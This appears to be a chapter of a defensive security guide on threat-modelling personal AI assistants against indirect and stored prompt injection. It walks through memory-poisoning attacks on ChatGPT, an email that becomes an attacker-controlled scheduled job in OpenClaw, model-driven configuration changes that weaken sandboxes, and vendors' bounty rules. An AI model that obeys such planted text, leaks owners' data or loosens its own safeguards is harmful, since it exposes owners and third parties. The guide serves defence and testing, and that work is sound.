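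### What an owner can reasonably notice

Developers also ask owners to watch for attacks. When Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an assistant for general office work, in January 2026, its help page advised users to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) replied that it isn't fair to ask this of people who aren't programmers, but he credited Anthropic with being honest about the risk, since it can't guarantee that its defences will stop every future attack.

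OpenAI advises users to check confirmation requests carefully and to give explicit instructions rather than broad ones such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". It also compares prompt injection to scams, which nobody has fully eliminated either. The Decoder objects that this comparison shifts responsibility to users. It argues that people can learn to recognize scams, but prompt injection exploits a weakness in the model, which OpenAI has to fix.

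The developers have a point, because no one else knows what the owner wanted. A narrow request also gives an attacker less room, and almost anyone can write one. But the evidence on noticing attacks supports Willison. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people use assistants the researchers had compromised for tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Only 8.6% of those who had seen a general disclaimer at the start reported anything, compared with 20% of those who had a constant reminder on the screen and 25% of those who got an alert that interrupted their work when the assistant's output was suspicious. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified the attack.

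Technical experts did slightly worse than the others under all three kinds of warning, so Willison's objection probably applies to programmers too. In most of these tasks the attack changed the assistant's answer, for instance by moving one candidate up a ranking, so there was often no strange action to notice.

A developer can reasonably expect an owner to say whether she wants to send a particular letter to a particular address, if the software shows her both and seldom asks. It is unreasonable to expect her to work out from the assistant's behaviour that a stranger is steering it, and developers whose threat model depends on her doing so should count the attack as unstopped.

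## Imported text that is stored and read again later

A stored injection is an indirect prompt injection that the assistant saves to memory, notes or files and reads again in a later session. Many assistants keep notes on their owner's preferences, save summaries of documents and run scheduled jobs, and text from a stranger's email can get into any of these. An owner is even less likely to notice an attack when the hostile text arrived weeks earlier and nobody has opened the stranger's email in the current session.

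Storage gives the attacker more attempts for the same effort. Suppose a hostile note has a 2% chance of working each time the assistant loads it, and the assistant loads it once a day. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 30 days would be 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. The true figure is probably lower because repeated attempts are not fully independent, but the owner's requests change from day to day, and the note only has to work with one of them.

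### False memories in ChatGPT

In 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory so that it could carry facts about a user from one conversation to the next. In May of that year, Johann Rehberger showed that other people's text, in a shared document or an image, could cause ChatGPT to save false facts about the user to this memory, such as that the user's age was 102. OpenAI closed his report, treating the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability.

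In September 2024, Rehberger published a more serious version. A web page made ChatGPT's Mac application save an instruction to put the user's messages and ChatGPT's answers into the address of an image on his server. ChatGPT loaded its memory into every new conversation, so it went on sending him the text long after the user had left the page. OpenAI closed this outgoing route, which removed one sink, but the source remained because web pages could still plant memories. An alert user had a chance to stop the attack, since ChatGPT displayed a short notice when it updated its memory and let users delete entries.

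### How an email becomes the owner's scheduled job

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) traces a longer path through OpenClaw's code as of late April 2026. Maloyan and Namiot call an attack a "sleeper channel" when a stranger's text enters by one route, stays in storage, and later takes effect by another route without further contact from the stranger. Their main scenario has five steps.

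1. An attacker emails a harmless-looking tip about running a daily health check. It includes a web address that should receive the results. OpenClaw puts its markers for external text around the email and adds a security warning.
2. The assistant summarizes the email in a memory note and copies the address into it.
3. Days later, the owner asks the assistant to set up the daily health check "we got the email about". The assistant retrieves the note.
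4. It creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address. Only the owner may create such jobs, and OpenClaw treats this one as hers.
5. The scheduler runs the job at the set time, without involving the model.

The attacker chose the address at the start, and it never changes. The software's view of who is responsible for it does change.

| Where the address is | Who chose it | Whom the software treats as responsible |
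|---|---|---|
| Email | The attacker | An outside sender |
| Memory note | The attacker | The assistant, which wrote the note |
| Scheduled job | The attacker | The owner |

The software first loses track of where the address came from when the assistant writes the note, because no later check reads the markers around the email. It does so again when the assistant creates the job, because OpenClaw checks whose session it is but not the source of the address. If the owner sees the tool call, she sees the health check she asked for but no sign that a stranger supplied the address.

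Maloyan and Namiot tested the last part of this route on one unnamed leading model. They gave it OpenClaw's warning, the note inside its markers, and the owner's request. The model created a job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials, and in 7 of 10 trials of a two-stage version. These samples are small, and the true rate behind the second result could be from about 35% to 93%. The owner had also asked for what the email proposed, so the model wasn't disregarding her request. The test is better evidence about the limits of warnings than about how easily models are fooled, because a warning that text is untrustworthy doesn't specify what to do when the owner asks the assistant to use that text.

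Other assistants have the same weakness. In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined the programs that assemble the model's context in 12 products, including OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex. Developers train models to give some message roles more weight than others. Tool results usually arrive in a low-ranking role and disappear when the session ends, whereas memory files often load in a higher role and return in every later session. A stranger's text that reaches a memory file can therefore move to a higher role and persist across sessions. In OpenClaw, files describing the assistant's identity and tools load in the highest role, and its dated memory notes load in the second highest. Li and colleagues found 282 context sources that were open to this kind of promotion and built working attacks on all 12 products. The count doesn't indicate how often attacks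 succeed. Some vendors, including those of Codex and Gemini CLI, have since released changes.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* reports on 12 attack scenarios against a live OpenClaw installation with four models. It divides what the assistant stores into capabilities (such as skills), identity and knowledge. Poisoning any one of the three raised the average attack success rate from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%. These rates don't measure how likely a given email is to end up in memory, so a designer has to test the saving and the later effect separately. RedClaw-Bench, the test set in *AutoRedClaw* (2026), does this by reporting the attacker's later action as a separate result and keeping 30 same-session attacks apart from those that pass through storage.

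### Trusted files with strangers' words in them

OpenClaw's developers assume that the computer it runs on is within a trusted administrative boundary. The security policy in OpenClaw's repository therefore classifies the assistant's memory files as "trusted local state" and excludes reports of attacks that require write access to them. This reasoning is sound for an intruder on the owner's machine, because anyone who can edit the memory files can probably edit the configuration too and has no need to trick the model.

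The sender of the health-check email cannot access the disk, but the assistant can, and it writes the sender's address into a memory file on his behalf. No intruder has touched the file, but part of its content comes from a stranger, so the authorship claim about sessions also applies to files. The fact that only trusted parties can change the file is not a reason to trust all the words in it.

The policy only covers which reports the developers will treat as vulnerabilities, so it doesn't commit them to believing everything in memory. But a designer who copies the phrase "trusted local state" into a threat model could easily leave memory off the list of sources. It would be clearer to write that other users of the machine cannot alter the memory files, but that the files may contain text from anyone whose content the assistant has read.

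### The provenance gate

Maloyan and Namiot describe their attacker as "untrusted-but-admitted", meaning that the owner doesn't personally trust them but has switched on a channel that delivers their content. The attacker could be a member of a group chat, an email sender, the author of a web page or the publisher of an installed component. They have no access to the machine and cannot pass as the owner in her private chat with the assistant. Their capabilities depend on which features she has enabled, so the paper defines three configuration profiles.

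| Profile | What is enabled | Scenarios that become possible |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Messaging only, without skills, commands or file access | None of the paper's four |
| P1, the baseline | Memory, skills and access to the computer, with a confirmation the first time the assistant uses each tool | An email saved in memory later causes private data to leave by email |
| P2 | Scheduled jobs, outgoing network requests, skills from third parties, and write access to the workspace from group chats | The health-check job, a hostile skill planted from a group chat, and a changed start-up file |

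This format is useful for any threat model because it ties each attack to a setting the owner can turn off. Only the health-check route has a full trace through the code. The other three routes are sketches with some steps still unconfirmed.

Their proposed defence attaches provenance labels outside the model. Each label records the channel, the person and the device that a piece of text came from. Anything the assistant derives from several texts inherits all their labels:

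origins(new text) = origins(input 1) ∪ origins(input 2) ∪ …

Before any action that has effects outside the session, a gate collects the origins of everything that has been in the context since the session began. It treats the model's wording of the tool call as derived from all of that content, so the model cannot make a stranger's text trusted by rephrasing it. The gate allows the action if the owner trusts every origin, or if she has approved that exact action on a separate device that the model cannot send anything to. Each approval works once. If the origin of any input is unknown, the gate blocks the action.

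In the health-check case, the inputs come from the owner and the email's sender. The sender isn't on the owner's trusted list, so the gate blocks the job from being created and can report the email as the reason.

Maloyan and Namiot have built only part of this. Their code passes 42 software tests: 23 of the decision rules, 13 confirming that the relevant OpenClaw code exists where they claim, three replaying the health-check attack in a mock system, and three of an adapter that covers five of the ten necessary checkpoints. They also prove that the gate never lets through an untrusted action without approval, but the proof assumes, among other things, that every read and write passes through a checkpoint. They haven't measured how often attacks succeed against the gate or how much ordinary work it blocks, but they have published a plan to do so. The plan includes at least 200 runs per condition,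 50 harmless turns between the arrival of the text and its effect, and 50 ordinary tasks to measure how much work the gate blocks.

The owner could face frequent approval requests, because the gate counts everything in the context. Suppose the assistant has 40 memory notes, four of which derive from strangers' text, and loads five at random in each session. The chance that at least one of the five carries a stranger's label is about 43%. In those sessions, she would have to approve every email she wants to send, and she would soon face the long series of prompts that people stop reading. An assistant that loads all 40 notes would require these approvals in every session. To avoid this, it would have to load fewer notes or keep strangers' text out of the planning model's input.

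### DualView's two versions of each file

CaMeL and FIDES hide imported text from the planning model by replacing it with a variable. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *DualView*, point out that such defences track the text only inside the assistant's context. If the assistant saves the text to a file and opens the file a week later, it can come back as ordinary trusted data, and the planning model then reads the attacker's words directly.

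Saving the variable's name instead of the text would fix this, but the owner would open her notes and find only placeholders. DualView therefore keeps two views of her files and other channels. If she asks the assistant to save a summary of market news to a file, she sees the real summary, while the assistant sees a symbol in place of the strangers' text, even when it reads the file back later. Programs on her computer also need the original text, so DualView sends each tool call to the appropriate view and keeps the two views synchronized. It runs as an OpenClaw plugin and doesn't change the tools themselves.

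In tests by its developers, DualView blocked every indirect prompt injection, including the stored ones, and the assistant stayed almost as useful as an unprotected one. If outside researchers confirm this, DualView will offer a much better trade-off between security and usefulness than the early versions of CaMeL and FIDES did.

When a symbol stands in for a stranger's text, the assistant can't follow instructions in that text, but the value the symbol stands for may still be false. A forged account number in the saved summary could send a payment to the wrong place unless another check examines where the number came from. DualView also works through the assistant's tool calls, so it may have no record of a paragraph the owner copies by hand into a new document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) argues more generally that a guarantee based on tracking holds only for what the tracking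 covers, which is rarely everything.

### Keeping labels on stored text

A designer can apply the same principles to any assistant that stores text.

1. Label every item when it arrives, with its author, channel and date. Keep the label in a separate record that the assistant cannot edit, and treat an item without a label as untrusted.
2. Give each new text the lowest trust level among its inputs. If the assistant summarizes two emails from a colleague and one from a stranger, the summary is only as trustworthy as the stranger's email. Separate summaries would avoid downgrading the colleague's.
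3. Let only an act of the owner raise that level, and only for the particular fact or action she has examined.
4. Give stored text an expiry date, and let anything derived from it inherit the earliest date among its inputs.
5. Record which items went into each new one, so that someone can later find everything derived from a bad item.

Label inheritance is easy to implement incorrectly. Choi and colleagues found that the successful forged-data attacks on CaMeL's normal mode worked because the implementation failed to pass on the label when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's result. The value then went through the policy check as if it were trusted.

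Labels should also cover implicit flows. If the assistant saves "use the new supplier" because of a claim in a document, the note should inherit the document's label, even if the owner suggested the wording. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows formally that labels that don't track this influence leave some plans unprotected.

The third step needs care because owners speak loosely. When the owner asked for the health check "we got the email about", she endorsed the idea of a daily check. She hadn't seen the address, so her request shouldn't raise its trust level. The software should show her the address and where it came from, then ask her to confirm it. The assistant must never be able to write that confirmation itself, just as it must never be able to write to a list of approved accounts.

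Expiry dates limit how many times an attack in saved text can be attempted. For the note with a 2% chance per day, removing it after 14 days instead of 30 would lower the calculated risk from 45% to 25%. This works only if rewriting the text doesn't extend its expiry date. If a document arrives on 1 March with a 30-day limit and the assistant writes a memory entry from it on 20 March, the entry should expire on 31 March. Otherwise, an assistant that regularly rewrites its notes could preserve the attacker's text indefinitely.

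Bhattarai and Vu also propose using labels to decide what the assistant may save. For many owners, this is the simplest protection. An assistant can summarize a stranger's email without saving anything from it.

### Cleaning up after one hostile document

Suppose the example assistant's owner downloads a supplier's price list containing hidden text that gives a false payment contact. Over the next two weeks, the assistant uses the list in three summaries, then writes two memory entries based on those summaries.

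| Item | Made from | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary A, of the price list | The document | Delete |
| Summary B, a weekly report | The document and the owner's own notes | Rebuild from her notes |
| Summary C, a comparison of suppliers | The document and two other price lists | Rebuild from the other two |
| Memory entry 1, the payments contact | Summary A | Delete |
| Memory entry 2, a preferred supplier | Summary B | Delete, and let the owner restate her preference |

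When the owner discovers the hidden text, she deletes the document, but the three summaries and two memory entries it influenced remain. Searching for the file's name may turn up the summaries, but the memory entries probably contain neither the name nor the suspicious wording. The records of what each item came from link the document to the three summaries, and the summaries to the two entries.

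The owner should first pause scheduled jobs and close open sessions, because an assistant that still has the false contact in its context can write it back into a clean memory. She can then remove or rebuild the five items and delete the document. If she keeps a copy as evidence, she should store it where the assistant cannot read it. She should also add a note to old backups, since restoring one would bring the entries back.

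She should also review what the assistant did while any of the six items was in its context, because deleting a memory entry doesn't recall an email or reverse a payment. If the assistant has sent the false contact to colleagues, she will have to tell them, because their assistants may have saved it too.

If the assistant records everything in a session as an input to everything it writes there, a cleanup will find more of the affected notes, but it will also list harmless ones from the same session. It is better for the owner to review the list than for the software to delete the notes automatically.

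Many owners have no such records. When Maloyan and Namiot examined OpenClaw and a similar assistant, Hermes Agent, neither had an enforced provenance mechanism by default. An owner without these records can restore the assistant's memory and scheduled jobs from a backup made before the document arrived, and check by hand any files the assistant has written since. She will lose two weeks of good notes along with the two bad entries, and the method works only if she kept dated backups and knows when the document arrived.

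## Judging a finished threat model and the reports made against it

Whoever writes a threat model is badly placed to judge it, because they are likely to overlook the same assumptions again when reviewing it. Another reviewer, such as a colleague, a customer's security officer or an owner deciding whether to connect her mailbox, can ask these ten questions without knowing much about language models.

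| Question | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| Whose information can the assistant reach? | The author mentions only the owner's, though her mailbox is full of other people's confidences |
| Who can write to each source? | "The user is trusted" appears as the reason imported text needs no control |
| What exact text reaches the model? | The author describes what the owner sees on her screen |
| Which sinks can each source influence? | The list has only tools, and leaves out memory, loaded images and the answer to the owner |
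| What still works if someone completely misleads the model? | The author names a filter as the only defence, or relies on a warning in the prompt or a better model |
| What does each permission cover? | The author lists tools, with no limits on recipients, amounts or files |
| What does the owner see before she approves an action? | A description that the assistant wrote |
| How often did attacks succeed in tests? | One percentage, without the model, the settings or the number of trials |
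| What happens after a successful attack? | Someone deletes the hostile email, and nobody traces the notes the assistant made from it |
| Who accepts each remaining risk? | Nobody, or an owner who has never heard of it |

The claim "the user is trusted" is hard to dispute because it is usually true. When a threat model uses it to justify a decision, a reviewer can test the decision by replacing "the user" with "everyone who has written something the assistant reads". For example, few designers would agree that outgoing email needs no check because all those people are trustworthy.

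If a filter is the only defence, the reviewer should ask what happens to an attack that gets past it. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, distinguish controls that only describe a boundary to the model, such as a warning around an email, from controls that enforce one, such as removing the hostile text. If q is the share of cases in which the hostile text still reaches the model, the overall risk is

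R = q × p_open + (1 − q) × p_closed

where p_open is the chance of a violation when the model can read the text, and p_closed is the chance when it can't. A warning leaves q at 1, so the whole risk depends on how the model behaves.

Suppose a filter removes 95% of hostile emails and the model follows the instructions in 20% of those it reads. If removed emails never lead to a successful attack (p_closed = 0), the attack succeeds 0.05 × 20% = 1% of the time. An attacker who rewrites the email until it always passes the filter raises q, the probability of passing, to 1 and the success rate to 20%. If ordinary software also checks each tool call and misses one forbidden action in 100, that 20% falls to 0.2%.

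### What OpenClaw accepts as a vulnerability

An assistant's developers need a rule for sorting the attack reports they receive from users. OpenClaw's developers close a report without action if it shows only a prompt injection, with no bypass of a policy, a login or a sandbox. They regard warnings and other guardrails in the prompt as ways to reduce abuse, and they say it is a common misreading to think that an injection alone proves a login bypass.

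By this rule, the forwarded bank statement isn't a vulnerability. The owner had logged in, the settings let the assistant read and send mail, and the attack didn't escape from a sandbox.

In spring 2026, the developers did accept two reports of problems that began with a misled model. Both concerned the tool that lets the assistant change OpenClaw's configuration. Only the owner's sessions have this tool, and a guard was supposed to stop the model from using it to change settings reserved for the owner.

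GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026), published on 25 April as GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc, lists settings that the guard failed to cover, including the sandbox, plugins, login, encryption and the choice of MCP servers. A misled model could change these settings permanently. The developers rated the problem medium (6.0 out of 10) because an attacker could not use it to take over an installation remotely without logging in. Their fix, in version 2026.4.20, extended the guard to more settings.

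OpenClaw's developers soon replaced the extended guard with the short list of permitted changes in version 2026.4.23. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), published on 5 May as GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, they had kept the list of forbidden settings by hand, and it hadn't kept up as OpenClaw grew. The model could still change settings that affected command execution, network traffic, credential forwarding and memory.

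The developers rated this second problem high because the guard was the explicit boundary between the owner's settings and the model, which they don't count as a trusted principal. The two scores also rest on different estimates of the damage, with no loss of private data in the April score and a serious loss in the May score.

The same hostile email could therefore lead to a closed report or a public advisory, depending on whether the developers had added a check that it had to get past. The owner might well prefer a changed network setting to a leaked bank statement, but it still makes sense to treat settings as special because a model that switches off the sandbox makes every later attack easier.

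A reviewer should also look for ways around such a guard. A default OpenClaw installation lets the assistant run any command on the machine, so a misled model could presumably edit the configuration file with an ordinary command. The guard protects much better if the owner has also restricted which commands the assistant can run.

### The reporting rules of four AI companies

Microsoft rates a prompt injection by its effect on someone other than the attacker. An attack that steals another user's data, or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, is critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and important if they have to click at least once. EchoLeak, which needed no click, meets the description of a critical attack. Microsoft doesn't count extracting a service's standing instructions as a vulnerability. Its reward programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot typically pays nothing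 for injections that affect only the attacker, and the same exclusion applies to the consumer version. The exclusion is reasonable because someone who misleads an assistant in their own account has harmed nobody else.

Google evidently pays for the consequence of a prompt injection and treats the injection itself as a content problem. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a reward programme for flaws in Google's AI products and asked people to report problems with content through the products' own feedback buttons. SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections are outside the programme's scope, but attacks that change a victim's account or data are inside it. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples of attacks that qualify, both of which are injections. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends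 the attacker a summary of the victim's email.

OpenAI (2026) opened a separate programme in March for safety and abuse problems, including ones that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. A report of an indirect injection qualifies if the attacker's text makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least 50% of the time. This threshold lets OpenAI's staff confirm a report in a few tries. But it excludes an injection that works 5% of the time, which could still harm many owners if it were on a public web page.

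Under its May 2026 policy on the reporting platform HackerOne, Anthropic rewards reports about its infrastructure and code but excludes issues with the model's content and responses. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also excludes adversarial testing of its models, and gives a separate address for safety problems. Neither policy mentions indirect prompt injection, and an injection that makes Claude leak a file could count as either a code flaw or a model behaviour issue.

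That ambiguity has already caused trouble. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* describes how Rehberger used an injection to make Claude upload a user's data to his own Anthropic account. Anthropic first classed the attack as a model safety problem, then accepted that people should report such attacks as vulnerabilities. Microsoft's rule is easier to apply because it depends on what happened to the victim, regardless of which part of the system failed.

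### When an attack works but breaks no promise

Good arguments support OpenClaw's narrow rule. The developers tell owners to assume that someone can manipulate the model, so a report that someone has done so adds little. Such a report also gives the developers no faulty code to correct. They could add a warning about the text used in the attack, but a reworded version might work the next day, and an advisory announcing a fix would give owners false confidence. A clear rule also directs researchers towards controls that developers can repair.

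One objection to this rule is that an owner whose bank statement went to a stranger has lost her privacy whether or not the attack crossed a stated boundary. The rule also favours developers who promise little, because under it a product with no stated boundaries can have no vulnerabilities.

A change in wording can therefore affect whether a report shows a broken promise. In earlier documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic wrote that the program could write only inside the project's folder, and called this "a clear security boundary". In a later version, Anthropic explains that the boundary is a permission prompt, and that a command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. The later text is more accurate and better for users. But a researcher who gets an approved command to write outside the folder can no longer point to a broken promise, as the old wording would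 have allowed.

Developers can also exclude a problem from rewards by listing it as a known issue. Google did this for data theft and code execution through prompt injection in Antigravity, its programming tool. Willison noted that this made reports of them ineligible for rewards while Google worked on the problems. Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* that Google began documenting these issues publicly after researchers had started to report them. Such a list saves Google from paying many people for one discovery, and it also warns users.

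Vendors serve users worse when they pay for a report but keep the flaw private. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, the three companies paid a researcher for injection attacks on tools that read GitHub data, but published no advisories. People running an affected version may never have learned that they were exposed.

Both sides of this argument could accept a two-part test. The developers would ask whether outside text caused harm during an ordinary request, on settings they supply or recommend. They would also ask whether the text bypassed a control they had promised.

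- Harm through a broken control is a vulnerability, and owners should get a fix and a public advisory. The two OpenClaw reports belong here.
- Harm without a broken control is a design risk. The developers needn't pretend that they can patch it, but they should add it to the threat model, consider a safer default, and tell owners. The forwarded bank statement belongs here.
- A change in the model's behaviour that harms nobody is feedback. An email that makes the assistant write its summary in rhyme belongs here.

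Google has used a category similar to the design risk, called an abuse risk, which its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when used in an unexpected way. Such risks are often inherent in the feature, so Google looks for protections and often leaves the feature switched on.

The definition of harm for personal assistants should include false statements that the owner is likely to act on. An email that puts a false account number in a summary changes only the assistant's output, but the owner may lose money by believing it. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, the rules of a reward programme for flaws in AI systems, has a narrower test, which is whether an injection achieved an unauthorized read, write or execution. It treats changed output as a problem with the model.

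### Testing the assistant

A tester can check many of a threat model's claims by running harmless attacks on the assistant. The tester needs spare email, calendar and file accounts with no real data, a web server whose log they can read, and the same assistant settings the owner uses.

1. Plant a harmless marked instruction in every source, including the parts that the owner can't see. Each one should ask for an action that leaves a trace, such as sending a unique code to another address that the tester controls. A different code for each source reveals which one caused an effect. Plant some false data without instructions as well, such as a wrong phone number.
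2. Make ordinary requests, such as a summary of the morning's mail. Repeat each request with the same material but without the planted text.
3. Look for actual effects in the sent mail, the server log, the calendar, the files, the memory and the list of scheduled jobs. Don't accept the assistant's own account, because a successful attack may also make it hide what it did.
4. Start new sessions over the following days and look again, in case the assistant stored something.
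5. Leave the model out, and have a short program send forbidden tool calls directly to the software that is supposed to refuse them.
6. Repeat everything after each change of model, and after changes to the tools, the settings or the assistant's software.

Alpay and Alpay subtract the rate of the effect in runs without planted text from the rate in runs with it, since the effect sometimes happens anyway. If the assistant recommends a certain shop in 12 of 300 runs with the planted text and in 3 of 300 without it, the text accounts for 4% − 1% = 3 percentage points. They also record whether the marked text was still visible to the model after the defence ran. Without this record, a tester could credit the model with resisting an instruction it never received.

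*AgentSecBench* used two small models and scored the actions they proposed. A test of a finished assistant must also check which actions took place, because the software around the model may have stopped some.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the code reaches the tester's address, the assistant is vulnerable. If it doesn't, the assistant may still have leaked the same information in other words, and a skilled attacker would write something more persuasive than a plain marked instruction. The test is best at finding mistakes in how the assistant's parts are connected, such as a mail tool left available when it shouldn't be.

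The short program in step 5 stands in for a completely misled model. Its results don't depend on which model the assistant uses, and ordinary code always gives the same answer to the same call, so the tester needs only a few variants of each forbidden call.

Controls that depend on the model need many more trials. By the rule of three, a claim that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time needs about 300 trials without a success. If one attack succeeds, the claim needs about 473 trials. The trials should vary the wording and the owner's request, because repeating one email 300 times gives little evidence about any other email.

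Pooling trials can also mislead. If a tester spreads 300 trials evenly over the example assistant's 20 pairs of source and sink and no attack succeeds, each pair has been tested only 15 times. Even if attacks on a pair succeed 18% of the time, all 15 would fail about one time in 20.

Repeating the tests after a change of model matters because models differ so much, even those from the same developer. The owner should also find out whether her provider can replace the model without telling her. If it can, she needs to repeat the tests on a schedule.

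### The example assistant's completed threat model

The table below covers all 20 pairs in nine rows, because many pairs can share a control. Ordinary software enforces the limits on tools, recipients and addresses. It applies them before the assistant reads any outside content and keeps them in place until the session ends.

| Source | Sink | Control | Remaining risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
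| Email | Send an email | The recipient comes only from the owner's request, and she approves the exact message | She overlooks a false statement or a private detail in a reply | The owner |
| Invitation, document, web page | Send an email | A session that reads these has no tool for sending | A programming error leaves the tool available | The designer |
| Email, invitation, document | Fetch an address | The software allows only addresses that the owner typed | She copies a hostile address from an email herself | The owner |
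| Web page | Fetch an address | The assistant follows links only in a session without private files, mail or memory | A hostile page learns what she was searching for | The owner |
| Email, invitation, web page | Change a file | A session that reads these has no tool for changing files | A programming error leaves the tool available | The designer |
| Document | Change a file | The assistant can edit only the file she named, and the software lists every change and keeps the old version | She doesn't notice a false figure | The owner |
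| Email, invitation, web page | Write to memory | A session that reads these can't save anything | A programming error lets a note through | The designer |
| Document | Write to memory | The note keeps its source and expires after 30 days, and a session that loads it follows the rules for documents | A false note influences answers for up to 30 days | The owner |
| All four | Answer the owner | Plain text, with the author of each claim named, and she confirms payment details with the supplier by phone | She believes a false claim about something else | The owner |

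The designer accepts the risk of programming errors because the owner has no practical way to find them. The owner accepts the risks that come with features she wants, provided someone has explained them to her plainly. But she can't accept a risk on behalf of a friend who confided in her by email. She could keep such messages in a folder the assistant can't open.

In 12 of the 20 pairs, ordinary software blocks the action completely, and a tester can check this with scripted calls. The other eight depend partly on the model or on the owner's attention. Claiming an attack success rate under 1% for each of the eight would take 8 × 300 = 2,400 clean trials for every new model, which a developer can automate but an owner probably can't. If the owner has limited time, she should start with the pair in which one email leads to another, because nobody can recall a sent email.
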